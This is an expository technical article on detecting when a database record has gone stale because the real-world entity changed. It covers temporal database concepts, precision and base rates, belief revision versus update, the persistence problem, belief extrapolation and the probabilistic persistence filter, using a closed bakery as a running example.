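# Detecting that a specific entity's real-world status has changed since it was last observed

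## What it means for a record to go out of date

A database record describes something as it was when someone observed it, so the record can become false without being edited if that thing later changes. Suppose a surveyor sees a bakery trading in March 2025 and enters it in a map database as open. In September the baker retires and closes the shop, but nobody updates the record. A year later, people relying on the map still go to the bakery and find it closed.

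The bakery is the *entity*, the thing that the record describes. Its *status* is the recorded property that can change, such as whether a shop is open, a building is standing, or a politician is in office. The surveyor's visit is the *last observation*. A record that was true at its last observation and is false now is a *stale record*. A change that nobody reports to the database holding the record is a *silent change*.

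A database can miss a change that is widely known. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (Shrinivasan and Razniewski, 2022) gives the example of QAnswer, a question-answering system that on 11 March 2021 still named Donald Trump as president of the United States, seven weeks after he had left office. Few events leave more traces, so a program that compared QAnswer's answers with any newspaper would have caught the error, but the bakery may have left almost no traces. Map companies, statistical offices and the maintainers of knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as subject, property and value) hold millions of records and cannot recheck them all, so they look for ways to tell which ones are out of date. Cases like the bakery are a much harder test of these methods than cases like the president.

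### Two kinds of time

Database researchers distinguish the time when a fact is true from the time when a database contains it. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson et al., 1998) defines valid time as "the time when the fact is true in the modeled reality". Transaction time is the period during which the fact is current in the database, from when someone stores it until someone deletes it. Users normally supply valid times, while the system assigns transaction times, which cannot be in the future or change afterwards. Other writers often use "transaction time" more loosely to mean only the moment of entry. Shrinivasan and Razniewski, for example, give the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's residence in Madrid a valid time of 2010 and a transaction time of 2012.

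If the bakery opened in 2015, the fact that it is open has a valid time from 2015 to September 2025. Its transaction time began in March 2025 and is still running. The record is stale from the end of its valid time until the end of its transaction time. The database will log when someone amends the record, but it has no entry for when the bakery closed. Detecting staleness therefore means judging, for each record, whether its valid time has already ended.

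The date a record was last edited can differ from the date the place was last observed, and many databases do not keep the second date. An editor can correct the bakery's postcode without looking at the shop, which gives the record a new edit date, while a surveyor who goes back and finds nothing changed may leave no edit. Foursquare's *Places OS Data Schemas*, which documents an open dataset of points of interest (places listed on a digital map), defines three relevant dates. One is when a place entered the database and another is when it was marked as closed, but the company warns that neither is necessarily the day the place opened or closed. The third is when a web crawl, a user or a human checker last refreshed "any single reference" to the place, so a recent date may mean that someone visited the place or only that a program reread an old web page.

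### Errors that resemble staleness

Some false records were never true. The surveyor may have misread the sign or put the bakery on the wrong street. The distinction matters for detection because a record's age does not help identify a mistake made when the record was created. Shrinivasan and Razniewski call the repair of such a mistake a correction, as when an editor changes Einstein's country of birth from the United States to Germany. Foursquare's dataset also separates these cases, with different warning flags for a place that has closed, a place that seems not to exist at the given location, and a duplicate of another record.

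A record can also change when its subject has not, as when an editor adds Einstein's education to a knowledge graph in 2021. Most of the edits that Shrinivasan and Razniewski inspected were corrections or late additions like this one, so treating every edit as a change in the world would often be wrong. Similarly, Overture Maps, a project in which several companies pool their map data, warns in *GERS ID Stability* that a feature reported as added is new in the dataset and "not necessarily new in the world".

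Then a café moves into the bakery's old premises. Whether the record is now stale depends on what it described. If it described the business, the bakery has closed and the café needs its own record. If it described the shopfront, the same record needs new details. In OpenStreetMap's *Changeset*, a mapper commenting on a batch of edits says that volunteers in the mapper's city usually follow the shopfront convention, marking the unit as disused when a shop closes and updating it when a new one opens. Overture Maps instead tries to keep one identifier for each real-world entity. A museum that moves next door keeps its identifier, but a business that changes its name with no other continuity may get a new one. A program comparing the releases before and after the change would then report one place removed and another added. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a real change.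 A hurried checker could see a photograph of the café, lit and full of people, and confirm that the bakery is still open.

### Why totals do not help

Population-level drift is a different problem from a change in one entity's status. It is a change in the statistics of a whole dataset, such as a rising share of cafés among a city's shops. Engineers watch for it because a model trained on last year's data may do badly on this year's.

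Suppose a city has 10,000 shops, and a database lists every one of them correctly on 1 January. During the year, 800 shops close and 800 similar ones open. On 31 December the city still has 10,000 shops, with the same mix of trades in the same districts, so a statistical test correctly finds no drift between the two dates. But 800 of the old records, or 8%, are now false, and the 800 new shops have no record.

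National figures can come close to this. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counted 316,000 business births and 310,000 business deaths in 2023, rates of 11.0% and 10.8%. The difference is about 0.2% of all businesses, so the total barely changed in a year when more than one business in ten ceased to exist. These figures cover firms registered for VAT or payroll tax, and one firm may run many shops, so the death rate is not a rate of shop closures. Births and deaths can cancel out even more closely over a longer period. Ingham (2026), in *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline*, reports that a lender analysing ONS data counted 2,889,575 active businesses, 460 more than in 2019.

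Drift can also appear when no record has gone out of date. For example, a map project's totals jump when it adds a new supplier's data, even though the streets have not changed.

### What can reveal a stale record

Evidence that a record is out of date can come from the time elapsed since the entity was last observed, a new observation of the entity, a source that conflicts with the record, or a change in something related to the entity.

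Elapsed time is the cheapest, because it requires no new information about the entity. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, includes a formula by Heinrich and colleagues that estimates how likely a stored value is to be still valid:

probability = exp(−decline rate × age)

With a decline rate of 0.08 a year, a record that is eighteen months old scores exp(−0.12), or about 89%. Survival functions can be used to calculate the score for statuses that do not decline at a constant rate. Every bakery last seen on the same day gets the same score, whether it is still open or has closed, so the score alone can rank records for checking but cannot identify which bakery closed.

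A new observation can reveal that a record is out of date if the change is visible to the observer or instrument. Gonthier (2025), in *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information*, a review written for national mapping agencies, points out that a lawn turned into a car park does not show in height measurements but does show in a pair of aerial photographs. A bakery that has gone out of business looks the same from the air as one that is still trading, and may look the same from the pavement on a Sunday, when both are shut.

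Comparing sources is easier than visiting the bakery. If a directory lists it as closed and the map lists it as open, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sources may be out of date. The ONS removes a business from its register when turnover and employment have been zero for several periods, or when it receives notice that the business has ceased trading. If the bakery closes and the baker sends no notice, the register and the map will both wrongly list it as active for months.

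Related changes are the traces that a closure leaves in other data. Foursquare's *Introducing our improved “Closed” model* describes a program that looks for combinations of these traces, such as the word "closed" in a business directory together with six months without a user check-in. The program also considers whether anyone has posted a photograph in the past year. A lack of activity is informative only if the place used to have some. A popular restaurant that loses all its check-ins has probably shut, but a locksmith with no check-ins this year very likely had none last year either.

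The last two kinds of evidence can't reveal a change that leaves no trace in any other data. Someone can still estimate the odds of such a change from the time since the last observation, or check the entity directly.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a program flags records as stale. Its *recall* is the share of changed records that it flagged, and its *precision* is the share of flagged records that had changed. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all records whose status changed in the period, which the program does not affect.

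Imagine 100,000 records, of which 5% have changed. The program catches 90% of the changed records and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Unchanged | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

Of 14,000 flags, 4,500 are right, a precision of 32%. Two flags in three are wrong, from a program that handles nine records in ten correctly. In general, with recall *r*, base rate *b* and a share *f* of unchanged records wrongly flagged,

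precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

To reach 90% precision here without losing recall, the program would have to reduce *f* from 10% to about 0.5%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a program detects changes, because a program that called every record unchanged would be right 95% of the time and miss every change.

On a test set in which half the records have changed, the same program would produce 45,000 true flags and 5,000 false ones, a much higher precision of 90%. Researchers often balance their test sets this way, as Shrinivasan and Razniewski did when predicting whether footballers had changed teams. Their best model reached a precision of 81% and a recall of 85%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the players who had stayed. With those error rates and a base rate of 5%, precision would be about 18%. Footballers change teams more often than that, so the model's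 precision would be higher for them, but the published figure does not apply directly to a database of shops.

In practice, the base rate depends on which changes one counts and how often one checks. Overture Maps' *Keeping Overture Places Fresh with Combined Signals* (2026) says that one in four businesses opens, closes or relocates each year, but openings don't make existing records stale. The ONS business death rate for 2024 was 9.8%. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 0.8% a month, which would give the program in the table a precision of roughly 7%. Checking more often keeps a database fresher, but it lowers the base rate for each check and so makes each flag less reliable.

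A program with low precision can still be useful. Someone who checks only the 14,000 flagged records finds nine-tenths of the stale ones with a seventh of the work of checking every record. But when an agency must send a person to each flagged place, most of the cost comes from wrong flags, and Gonthier lists over-detection among the main problems that keep change detection out of routine use.

### Changes missing from the labels

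All these measures assume that the tester knows which records really changed. Usually the tester has only labels, which depend on somebody having noticed the change. SafeGraph, a company that sells data on places, marks a place as closed when it repeatedly disappears from a source that used to list it, and dates the closure to the month in which it first disappeared. If the bakery's listing stays up after it closes, this method never marks it as closed. According to SafeGraph's *October-2023 Release Notes (10/01/23)* (2023), the company applied a new closure flag to more than 300,000 places in the United States that had been "masquerading as 'open'" in its data, using January 1900 as a placeholder for the unknown closing dates. A test built from the previous release would have counted all of them as open.

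Shrinivasan and Razniewski acknowledge the same gap in their labels. They counted a property as changed if Wikidata held a new value dated within the period, but they note that editors may have omitted the event or entered it without a date.

Missing labels bias a test towards methods that draw on the same evidence as the labels, and they leave the bakery out of the measurement altogether. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 changes in the table left no trace, so the labels show only 4,000. A program that works from traces finds 3,600 of those and none of the rest. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 72%. A second program that also found the untraced changes would score worse, because each of those correct flags would count as an error.

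The way around this is to visit a random sample of places, including unflagged ones, and record what is there. That costs money, and it works better for shops than for facts about people. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found human labelling too expensive in most cases. More fundamentally, they found that for obscure entities it was unclear what source the labeller should consult.

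## Logic: how beliefs should change when the world may have changed

Suppose the map lists the bakery as open and a new directory lists it as closed. Logicians have studied since the 1980s what someone should believe after receiving a statement that conflicts with earlier beliefs. They usually start from a *belief set*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes as everything a person is committed to believing, including logical consequences the person may never have noticed. Deleting one sentence from the set is often not enough to remove that belief, because other sentences may still imply it.

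How a database should incorporate a new statement depends on whether the world has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish *revision*, which incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, which brings a database up to date after the world has changed. They argue that no single set of rules suits both.

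### Rules for revision

The rules for revision come from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and the theory is called AGM after their initials. Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2026), in the lecture *Formalization of belief change and stories in AI*, lists six rules in the form that Katsuno and Mendelzon gave them. After revising, a person believes the new statement. If the statement is compatible with the old beliefs, the person adds it and keeps all of them. The resulting beliefs are consistent unless the statement contradicts itself, and they do not depend on how it is worded. Under the last two rules, learning two things together has the same result as revising by the first and then adding the second, provided that the second is compatible with the result of revising by the first.

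These rules do not settle which old beliefs to give up. For that, Katsuno and Mendelzon used possible worlds, where a world is a choice of true or false for every statement under discussion. They proved that a method of revision obeys all six rules exactly when it ranks worlds by their closeness to the old beliefs and keeps the closest ones in which the new statement is true:

worlds after revision = the worlds satisfying the new statement that are closest to the old beliefs as a whole

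Update also keeps the closest worlds, but it measures closeness from each old world separately:

worlds after update = for each world the old beliefs allow, the closest worlds satisfying the new statement, all pooled together

### The book and the magazine

In Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and then learns that the book is there. The old beliefs are consistent with two worlds, "book only" and "magazine only". The new statement is true in "book only" and "both".

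To find the closest worlds, we need a way to measure the distance between worlds. *On the Semantics of Theory Change* (Revesz, 1993) describes Dalal's distance, which counts the statements on which two worlds differ.

| Old world | Distance to "book only" | Distance to "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Book only | 0 | 1 |
| Magazine only | 2 | 1 |

Revision selects the smallest number in the whole table, which is 0. This leaves "book only" as the only possible world, so the magazine is not on the table. The rule about compatible news gives the same answer. The news fits the old beliefs, so the person adds it to them, and "exactly one" together with "the book" rules out the magazine.

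Update takes the smallest number in each row. If only the book was on the table, nothing needs to change. If only the magazine was there, the smallest change is adding the book. Pooling the two results gives "book only" and "both", so the book is on the table and the magazine may or may not be.

Each answer is right for a different story. If someone looks at the table and reports seeing the book, the magazine can't be there. If someone puts a book on the table, we learn nothing about the magazine. Dupin de Saint-Cyr gives an example of the same form: a box holds either an apple or a banana. If we hear that there is no apple in it, we should conclude that there is a banana. If we hear that an apple thief has visited, we should allow that the box may now be empty. Both messages become the same formula, "no apple", so a program can't determine which operation to use from the formula alone.

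### A conflicting report about a shop

For the bakery, both operations lead to the belief that the shop is now closed. The beliefs recorded in the map allow only one possible world, in which the shop is open, and the directory's statement is true in only one, in which the shop is closed.

Revision treats the bakery's status as fixed, so the surveyor must have been wrong in March 2025. Under update, the surveyor was right and the bakery has closed since. An editor who thinks the record was an error should remove the claim that the bakery was ever open, and might also check the other shops the surveyor entered that day. If the editor thinks the bakery has closed since the survey, they should add an end date to the record and have no reason to doubt the surveyor's other entries from that day.

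With less complete information, the two operations can also give different results about the present. Suppose the surveyor's smudged notes showed only that exactly one of two neighbouring shops, the bakery and a florist, was trading. Under revision, a later report that the florist is trading implies that the bakery is closed. Under update, the bakery might still be open, because the florist could have opened in the meantime.

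Neither operation includes a test for which situation one is in. Dates help a little. If the directory describes the day of the surveyor's visit, either it or the surveyor is mistaken, but if it describes a day six months later, it could be mistaken or the shop could have closed. Boutilier (1995) argues in *Generalized Update* that both operations are too restrictive and that ordinary belief change involves elements of each. Hunter and Delgrande (2011) found in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* that revision and update can interact in ways that are not simple when someone's beliefs may be wrong and actions are also changing the world.

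Both operations also give priority to whatever arrived last. Revesz explains that revision treats the new information as more reliable than the old, while update treats it as more recent. A directory that has just reached the map company may be neither more reliable nor more recent than the map. For such cases Revesz proposes *arbitration*, which weighs old and new information equally and selects the worlds that best fit both. One version picks the world whose greatest distance from any account is smallest. If one map and one directory disagree, the result is a tie, because "open" and "closed" are each one step from the opposing account. A weighted version adds up the distances instead, so three directories that list the bakery as closed would outweigh one map that lists it as open. That makes sense only if the three listings were checked separately rather than copied from the same source.

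### The default that things stay as they were

Every database relies on the unstated assumption that recorded facts stay true until someone updates them. A shop recorded as open on Monday is still listed as open on Tuesday, although no one has checked. Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence* (1986), calls the task of justifying such inferences the persistence problem. For example, while sitting in the office, Kautz can infer that the car is in the parking lot because it was left there that morning.

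Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1985 that the obvious logical rule, which assumes no more changes than the known facts require, fails. In Kautz's simplified version of their example, John is alive and a gun is loaded at time 1, and someone fires the gun at John at time 3. If the gun is still loaded, John will be dead and the gun will be empty at time 4. But the facts also fit a history in which the gun becomes unloaded for no known reason before the shot and John survives. Neither history contains all the changes of the other plus some extra ones, so the rule permits both.

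Kautz's remedy is to let earlier facts persist for as long as possible. He compares two histories at the first moment when their changes differ and prefers the one with fewer changes at that moment. The mysterious unloading happens at time 2 or 3, when nothing changes in the other history, so the preferred history is the one in which the gun stays loaded and John dies. The rule works here because causes come before effects.

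Kautz then gives a case in which the rule fails. Suppose the car's owner learns at time 1000 that the car has gone. The rule delays every change as long as possible, so it puts the disappearance at the last moment before the discovery. Kautz calls this "clearly an unreasonable inference". A thief could have taken the car five minutes after the owner parked it, and there is no reason to think the theft more likely to have happened five seconds before the owner looked out of the window.

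The stolen car problem applies to stale records. Suppose the bakery that the surveyor saw open in March 2025 closed that September, and a checker finds it shut in March 2026. Kautz's rule would date the closure to just before the checker arrived. The record's present status would be right, but the closing date would be six months late. Anyone who used many such records to estimate how long shops survive would get lifetimes that are too long, and would then recheck shops too rarely. Kautz thought the solution was a richer theory of causation, because the rule used the order of events in time as a substitute for the order of cause and effect.

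### Belief extrapolation

A more modest approach is to leave the date of the change open. *Belief extrapolation*, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang develop in *Belief extrapolation (or how to reason about observations and unpredicted change)* (2011), starts from a series of dated observations and infers which unpredicted changes must have happened between them. An older paper by the same researchers, *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time* (posted online in 2024), develops much of the formal method.

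In this framework, time is a sequence of whole numbers. A *change* is a fact paired with a moment when it is false, having been true one step earlier. When the exact moment is unknown, the change is represented as a *surprise*, written ⟨f, t, t′⟩, which means that fact *f* was true at time *t* and stopped being true at least once by *t′*. An explanation is a set of surprises that makes all the observations consistent, assuming everything else persisted. It must contain no unnecessary changes, and its intervals should be as wide as the observations allow.

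For the stolen car, the only explanation of this kind is ⟨car in the lot, 0, 1000⟩. The theft could have happened at any step in between, and the method doesn't rank the last step above the others. For the bakery, the result is that it closed sometime between March 2025 and March 2026, which is all the two visits can establish.

To find explanations, a program records a persistence assumption for each fact between one observation that mentions it and the next. It then looks for minimal sets of assumptions to remove, where restoring any removed assumption would cause a contradiction. Engineers do the same when they look for the fewest faulty components that would explain a machine's behaviour, so programs built to diagnose machines can also work on databases.

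Lang, in *Belief Update Revisited* (2007), gives a three-day example about people in office and notes that it is a case of extrapolation.

| Day | Observation | What to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob heads the maths lab | Both will probably still be in post tomorrow |
| Tuesday | One of them has resigned | Exactly one is still in post |
| Wednesday | Charles now heads the maths lab | Bob resigned by Tuesday, and Alice is still in post |

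Nobody reported on Alice on Wednesday, but the news about Charles implies that Bob has left. Researchers also test language models on this kind of inference. Bob's departure explains Tuesday's resignation, so there is no longer any reason to think that Alice has left.

The ban on unnecessary changes is not quite enough to justify the last step. Alice may also have resigned by Tuesday, with Bob leaving on Wednesday. Neither change can be dropped, so the ban doesn't rule out this explanation. But it requires two changes instead of one. If each head has a 1% chance of leaving on any day, the explanation with only Bob's departure is about a hundred times as likely.

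Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang rank explanations in this way, and also take account of how long each fact has gone unobserved. Their illustration has two cats, Albert and Bart. Albert was asleep in the house at 6:00 and Bart was at 6:15. At 6:20 a cat is walking in the garden, too far away to recognise. If both are equally likely to go out in any given minute, the probability that it is Albert is

20 / (20 + 5) = 4/5

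because Albert has had twenty minutes in which to leave and Bart only five. If Albert is so lazy that the chance of leaving in any minute is a quarter of Bart's, the two explanations are equally likely.

The same calculation works for shops. Suppose someone last saw the bakery open in March and the florist open in December, and in January a passer-by mentions that one of the two has closed. If both close at the same low rate, the odds are ten to one that it was the bakery. A vague report can therefore still point to a particular record if the database keeps the date of each observation, not just the date of the last edit.

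One weakness of the method for real databases is that it assumes every observation is correct. If a typing error in a directory lists a trading bakery as closed, extrapolation infers that the bakery closed. When a surveyor next finds the shop open, extrapolation has to add a reopening, although neither event happened.

Minimising change also makes sense only when changes are rare. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang show that explanations with more changes become negligible if the chance of a change per step, multiplied by the number of steps, is far below one. The ONS rate of business deaths, around 10% a year, roughly meets that condition over a few months and clearly fails it over a decade. Even over a short period, minimising change can miss two changes that cancel out. If the bakery shuts in May and reopens under a new owner in July, visits in March and September both find it open, and minimising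 change leads to the conclusion that nothing happened.

### Objections to update

Extrapolation does much of what one might have expected update to do, and several researchers have asked what update is for. In *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994), Friedman and Halpern built a more general framework from time, knowledge and plausibility, and expressed both revision and update in it to compare their assumptions. They concluded that update depends on "several strong assumptions that may limit its applicability in AI".

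Lang shows that one of update's rules can block an obvious conclusion. Suppose that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and we see Bob walk out. Bob must have been the one inside, so the office is now empty. Update does not give this result, because it changes each possible world separately and then combines the outcomes. In the world with only Alice inside, "Bob is not in the office" is already true, so nothing changes and Alice is still there. In the world with only Bob inside, the office becomes empty. The combined result leaves open whether Alice is there.

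The problem arises because the rule treats each old world separately. Seeing Bob leave should eliminate the world in which only Alice was inside, but the rule can't use later news to eliminate an earlier possibility. Update fails for the same reason on the third day of the lab example, where it records that Charles has replaced Bob but yields no conclusion about Alice.

Lang concludes that the input to an update is the effect of an action, not an observation, and that updating by a statement means "make this true". Lang compares it to ordering a robot to change the world until the statement holds, when the robot never reports what it found. On this reading, the update in the lab example stands for the order "demote Bob and appoint Charles", which has no bearing on whether Alice has resigned.

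Although it isn't usually described this way, ordinary revision can reason about a changing world if every statement has a date. Lang takes up a point from later work by Friedman and Halpern, that revision needs a fixed language but not a fixed world. "The bakery is open" can change from true to false, but "The bakery was open on 3 March 2025" can't, so new evidence about the dated statement is evidence about something fixed. Extrapolation is one way of using revision to reason about change.

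A defender of update can answer that many database entries are orders or notices of change. Katsuno and Mendelzon's example is "increase Joe's salary by 5%". When a baker notifies the business register that the shop has stopped trading, the clerk needs to change that shop's status and leave its neighbours' statuses unchanged, which is what update does. Planning also requires projecting the effects of an action. Lang accepts this, and describes a cycle in which an agent projects what an action will do and then revises the projection after seeing the result.

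Lang also shows that update can be run backwards to infer something about the past. Suppose the robot obeys the order "make sure that the book or the magazine is on the floor", changing no more than it has to, and we then find the book on the floor. Either the book was already there or neither item was. We can infer this only if we know which order the robot received.

Another defence is to give up the more doubtful rules. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* (1999), compared ten update methods and found that most violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules. They argue that all but one of the violated rules are undesirable. Giving up such rules makes update more flexible but does not answer Lang's objection, because the rule that treats each old world separately is one that Lang lists as uncontroversial.

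Lang's objection seems to me decisive against using update to detect stale records, though update still has a role in record-keeping. A photograph, a directory entry or a surveyor's visit is an observation, and it is useful partly because of what it implies about the past and about other records. Update discards those implications. It is suited to recording a change that someone has already established, such as the bakery's closure.

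### When no report arrives

All these methods need a statement that carries information. A statement with no content, such as "the bakery is either open or closed", changes no beliefs under revision or update. Revision simply adds it, because it is compatible with any consistent beliefs. One of the rules for update is that a statement already believed leaves beliefs as they were, and everyone already believes this one. Extrapolation infers a surprise only when observations conflict with persistence, and a single visit in March 2025 creates no such conflict.

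If the bakery closes in September and nobody reports it, the logic still implies that it is open in October, and would imply the same a century later. Logicians can account for elapsed time, as Rens does in *A Stochastic Belief Change Framework with an Observation Stream* by giving each observation an expected lifespan, but even there an expired observation remains a default assumption until newer evidence overrides it.

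## Probability: how likely it is that a record still holds

The logical methods treat the bakery as open until someone reports otherwise. The probability that it is open can fall just because time has passed. It should fall further if someone looks for the shop and can't find it. How much further depends on how often people fail to find shops that are still there.

A method for combining the two comes from robotics. A robot that works in the same building for months keeps a map of doors, shelves and chairs, some of which move while it is elsewhere. *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) introduced the *persistence filter*, which calculates the probability that each mapped object is still there. A filter, in this sense, is a procedure that revises an estimate whenever an observation arrives. The mathematics is not specific to robots,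 so the examples here use shops.

### The persistence filter

Let *T* be the shop's *survival time*, counted from the day someone first recorded it. The shop is open until *T* and closed from then on, but its true state is hidden. Nobody knows *T*, so the calculation starts from a probability distribution over it. *F(t)* is the probability that the shop has closed by time *t*, and the survival function *S(t)* = 1 − *F(t)* is the probability that it lasts longer.

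The database receives only detections, each a yes or a no from someone who looked. An observer can make two kinds of error. The missed-detection rate *P_M* is the probability of a no when the shop is open, and the false-alarm rate *P_F* is the probability of a yes when it has closed. (A false alarm here means seeming to see a shop that has gone, not a wrong warning that it has closed.)

By Bayes' rule, at any time *t* from the latest observation onwards,

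P(open at *t*, given the observations) = P(observations, if open at *t*) × *S(t)* / P(observations)

If the shop is open now, it was open at every earlier observation, so each yes was correct and each no was a miss. The first term on the right is therefore the likelihood *ℓ*, the product of 1 − *P_M* for every yes and *P_M* for every no.

The denominator covers every possible history: the shop closed before the first observation, between two consecutive observations, or not at all. For each interval, the filter multiplies the probability that the shop closed in it by the probability of the observations given that closure, using *P_M* for observations before the closure and *P_F* for those after it. The exact closing date within an interval doesn't affect the probability of the observations, because nobody checked the shop during it, so a short sum replaces an integral over all possible dates.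 The filter spreads the probability of closing across the whole gap between two visits, whereas Kautz's rule put the theft of the car at the last possible moment.

The sum gets longer with each observation, but there is no need to start again each time. The filter stores *ℓ* and one other number, *L*, which is the part of the sum that covers closures before the latest observation. At the start *ℓ* is 1 and *L* is 0. When a new observation arrives:

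1. Add to *L* the chance that the shop closed since the previous observation, which is *ℓ* × [*F*(new time) − *F*(previous time)].
2. Multiply the result by *P_F* if the new observation is a yes, or by 1 − *P_F* if it is a no. This is the new *L*.
3. Multiply *ℓ* by 1 − *P_M* for a yes, or by *P_M* for a no.
4. The probability that the shop is open at time *t* is *ℓ* × *S(t)* / (*L* + *ℓ* × *S*(new time)).

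The update takes the same amount of work after a thousand observations as after one.

### A shop that someone fails to find

Suppose a shop has a *hazard rate* of 0.1 a year, roughly the British rate of business deaths. The hazard rate is the rate at which a status ends at a given moment, if it has lasted until then. Someone confirmed two years ago that the shop was open, and nobody has checked since. If the hazard rate is constant, the survival function is exp(−0.1 × *t*), so the probability that the shop is still open is exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. Two observers, each with both error rates at 0.2, then look for the shop at different times on the same day, and both report that it is not open.

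| | *ℓ* | *L* | Probability open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| One miss | 0.2 | 0.145 | 0.53 |
| Two misses | 0.04 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

Working in odds gives the same answer faster. The shop starts at about 4.5 to 1 in favour of being open. A no has probability 0.8 if the shop is closed and 0.2 if it is open, so each no divides the odds by four. Each yes multiplies them by four, so a no and a yes on the same day cancel out and the probability returns to 0.82.

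If the second observer comes a year later, the shop has had another year to close. The probability that it is still open falls from 0.53 to 0.48 before the visit, and then to 0.19 when the observer doesn't find it. Whether 0.53 is low enough to justify sending someone depends on how much the visit costs and how much harm a wrong record would do.

Rosen and colleagues tested the filter on simulated sightings of a single object and compared it with the simple rule of trusting the latest observation. A filter that used the correct distribution of survival times had the lowest average error throughout. One with a general-purpose distribution also beat the simple rule in most conditions. It did worse than the rule when observers rarely erred or visits were rare, because its estimate of the probability that the object was still there fell during long gaps, when the object often hadn't gone. Both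 filters were clearly better than the simple rule at deciding when to remove the object from the map. The simulated observers made independent errors at known rates, as the filter assumes, but few real sources of data about shops meet these assumptions.

### Misses that share a cause

The probability falls from 0.53 to 0.22 only if the second miss is independent of the first. Suppose instead that a camera van took two photographs of the bakery on the same Sunday, with the blinds down in both. A bakery that is still in business but looks closed in one photograph will look closed in the other, so the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.53.

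Many cases lie in between. Let *c* be the chance that whatever decided the first result also decides the second. After one miss, the probability of another is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2 if the shop is open and *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8 if it is closed. With *c* = 0.5, these are 0.6 and 0.9. The second miss therefore multiplies the odds that the shop is open by only two-thirds, and the probability falls to 0.43.

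The error from treating misses as independent grows with the number of observations. Ten independent misses would leave a probability of about four in a million that the shop is open. If all ten have one cause, such as ten directories copying the same mistaken closure notice, the correct probability is still 0.53.

Robots face this problem constantly, because their sensors detect only one side of an object and detect distant objects poorly. *Better Together* (Bateman, Harlow and Heckman, 2020) shows that a filter applied separately to each point on an object's surface deletes points that are still there but facing away. Bateman, Harlow and Heckman instead group the points on each object and calculate a single survival time for the group, since some part of the object is usually visible. They also discard an observation when the whole object is beyond the sensor's reliable range and fewer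 than 3% of its points are detected.

In 1,000 simulations with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, the separate filter was right about whether a point was still there 71.5% of the time. The grouped filter was right 94.2% of the time when its miss rate varied with distance, and 98.7% when it also discarded uninformative observations. On average, the separate filter removed points after 14% of their true lifetime, while the grouped filter with both corrections removed them after 79%.

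The grouped filter still treats misses as independent, multiplying the probabilities for all the points as if each had its own reason for going unseen. If a lorry parks in front of a nearby object with twenty points, the filter counts twenty separate misses even though the lorry caused them all, and the rule about distance doesn't apply. To avoid this, someone has to work out which observations could have revealed the object.

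### Choosing a survival curve

Before any observation arrives, the probability that a record still holds depends only on the survival function, so much of the later research is about how to obtain one. Rosen and colleagues recommend a constant hazard when little is known, because any other choice implies that change is more likely at some times than at others. Among distributions with a given average lifetime, the one with a constant hazard adds the least information beyond that average. A hazard of 0.1 a year means an average lifetime of ten years and a half-life of ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 years.

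Under a constant hazard, a business's age does not affect its chance of closing, so a bakery that has traded for fifty years is as likely to close next year as one that opened last week. That is implausible for shops, and there are several ways to relax the assumption.

One is the *Weibull* distribution, whose survival function is

*S(t)* = exp[−(*t* / *s*)^*k*]

where *s* sets the timescale and *k* the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls with age if *k* is below 1, and rises with age if *k* is above 1. With *s* at ten years, every shape gives the same 37% chance of lasting ten years, but the chance of lasting two is 64% for *k* = 0.5, 82% for *k* = 1 and 96% for *k* = 2.

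When the hazard varies with age, the probability that a shop is still open depends on its age as well as the date of the last visit. With *k* = 0.5, a shop that had just opened when someone saw it two years ago is still open with probability 0.64. If it was already ten years old at that visit, the probability is *S*(12) / *S*(10), or 0.91. A database therefore needs opening dates as well, but many, like Foursquare's, record only when a place entered the data.

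Another option is a mixture. Suppose half of all shops have a hazard of 0.02 a year and half 0.18, and nobody can tell which are which. The average for new shops is 0.1. After ten years, most of the higher-hazard shops have gone and about 83% of the survivors are lower-hazard shops, so the average hazard has fallen to 0.047 even though each shop's own hazard is unchanged.

Rosen and colleagues extend this idea to a continuous range of hazards for cases where even the order of magnitude is unknown. They give equal weight to each tenfold range between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 0.001 and 1 a year, a shop has a probability of 0.81 of lasting two years, almost the same as with a constant hazard of 0.1. Over twenty years, the probability is 0.49 with the range of hazards and 0.14 with the constant hazard. The choice of curve therefore matters much more after a long gap since the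 last visit than after a short one.

They also suggest learning a rate for each class of object. Anyone with enough dated histories can do this for bakeries or locksmiths, as researchers have done for footballers' moves between teams. The hazard can also vary with the date or time of day. In an office where things move only during working hours, the hazard is zero overnight.

### Things that come back

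*Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) identifies three limits of the original filter. The filter has only one hypothesis about how long a thing lasts, treats anything that disappears as gone for good, and needs its parameters set by hand.

The second limit matters for any shop that closes for repairs. If ten visitors in a row find the bakery shut and it then reopens, the filter must count either the ten misses or all the later sightings as errors, because it cannot represent a reopening. With error rates of 0.2, it takes nine or ten sightings to bring the probability back above 0.5.

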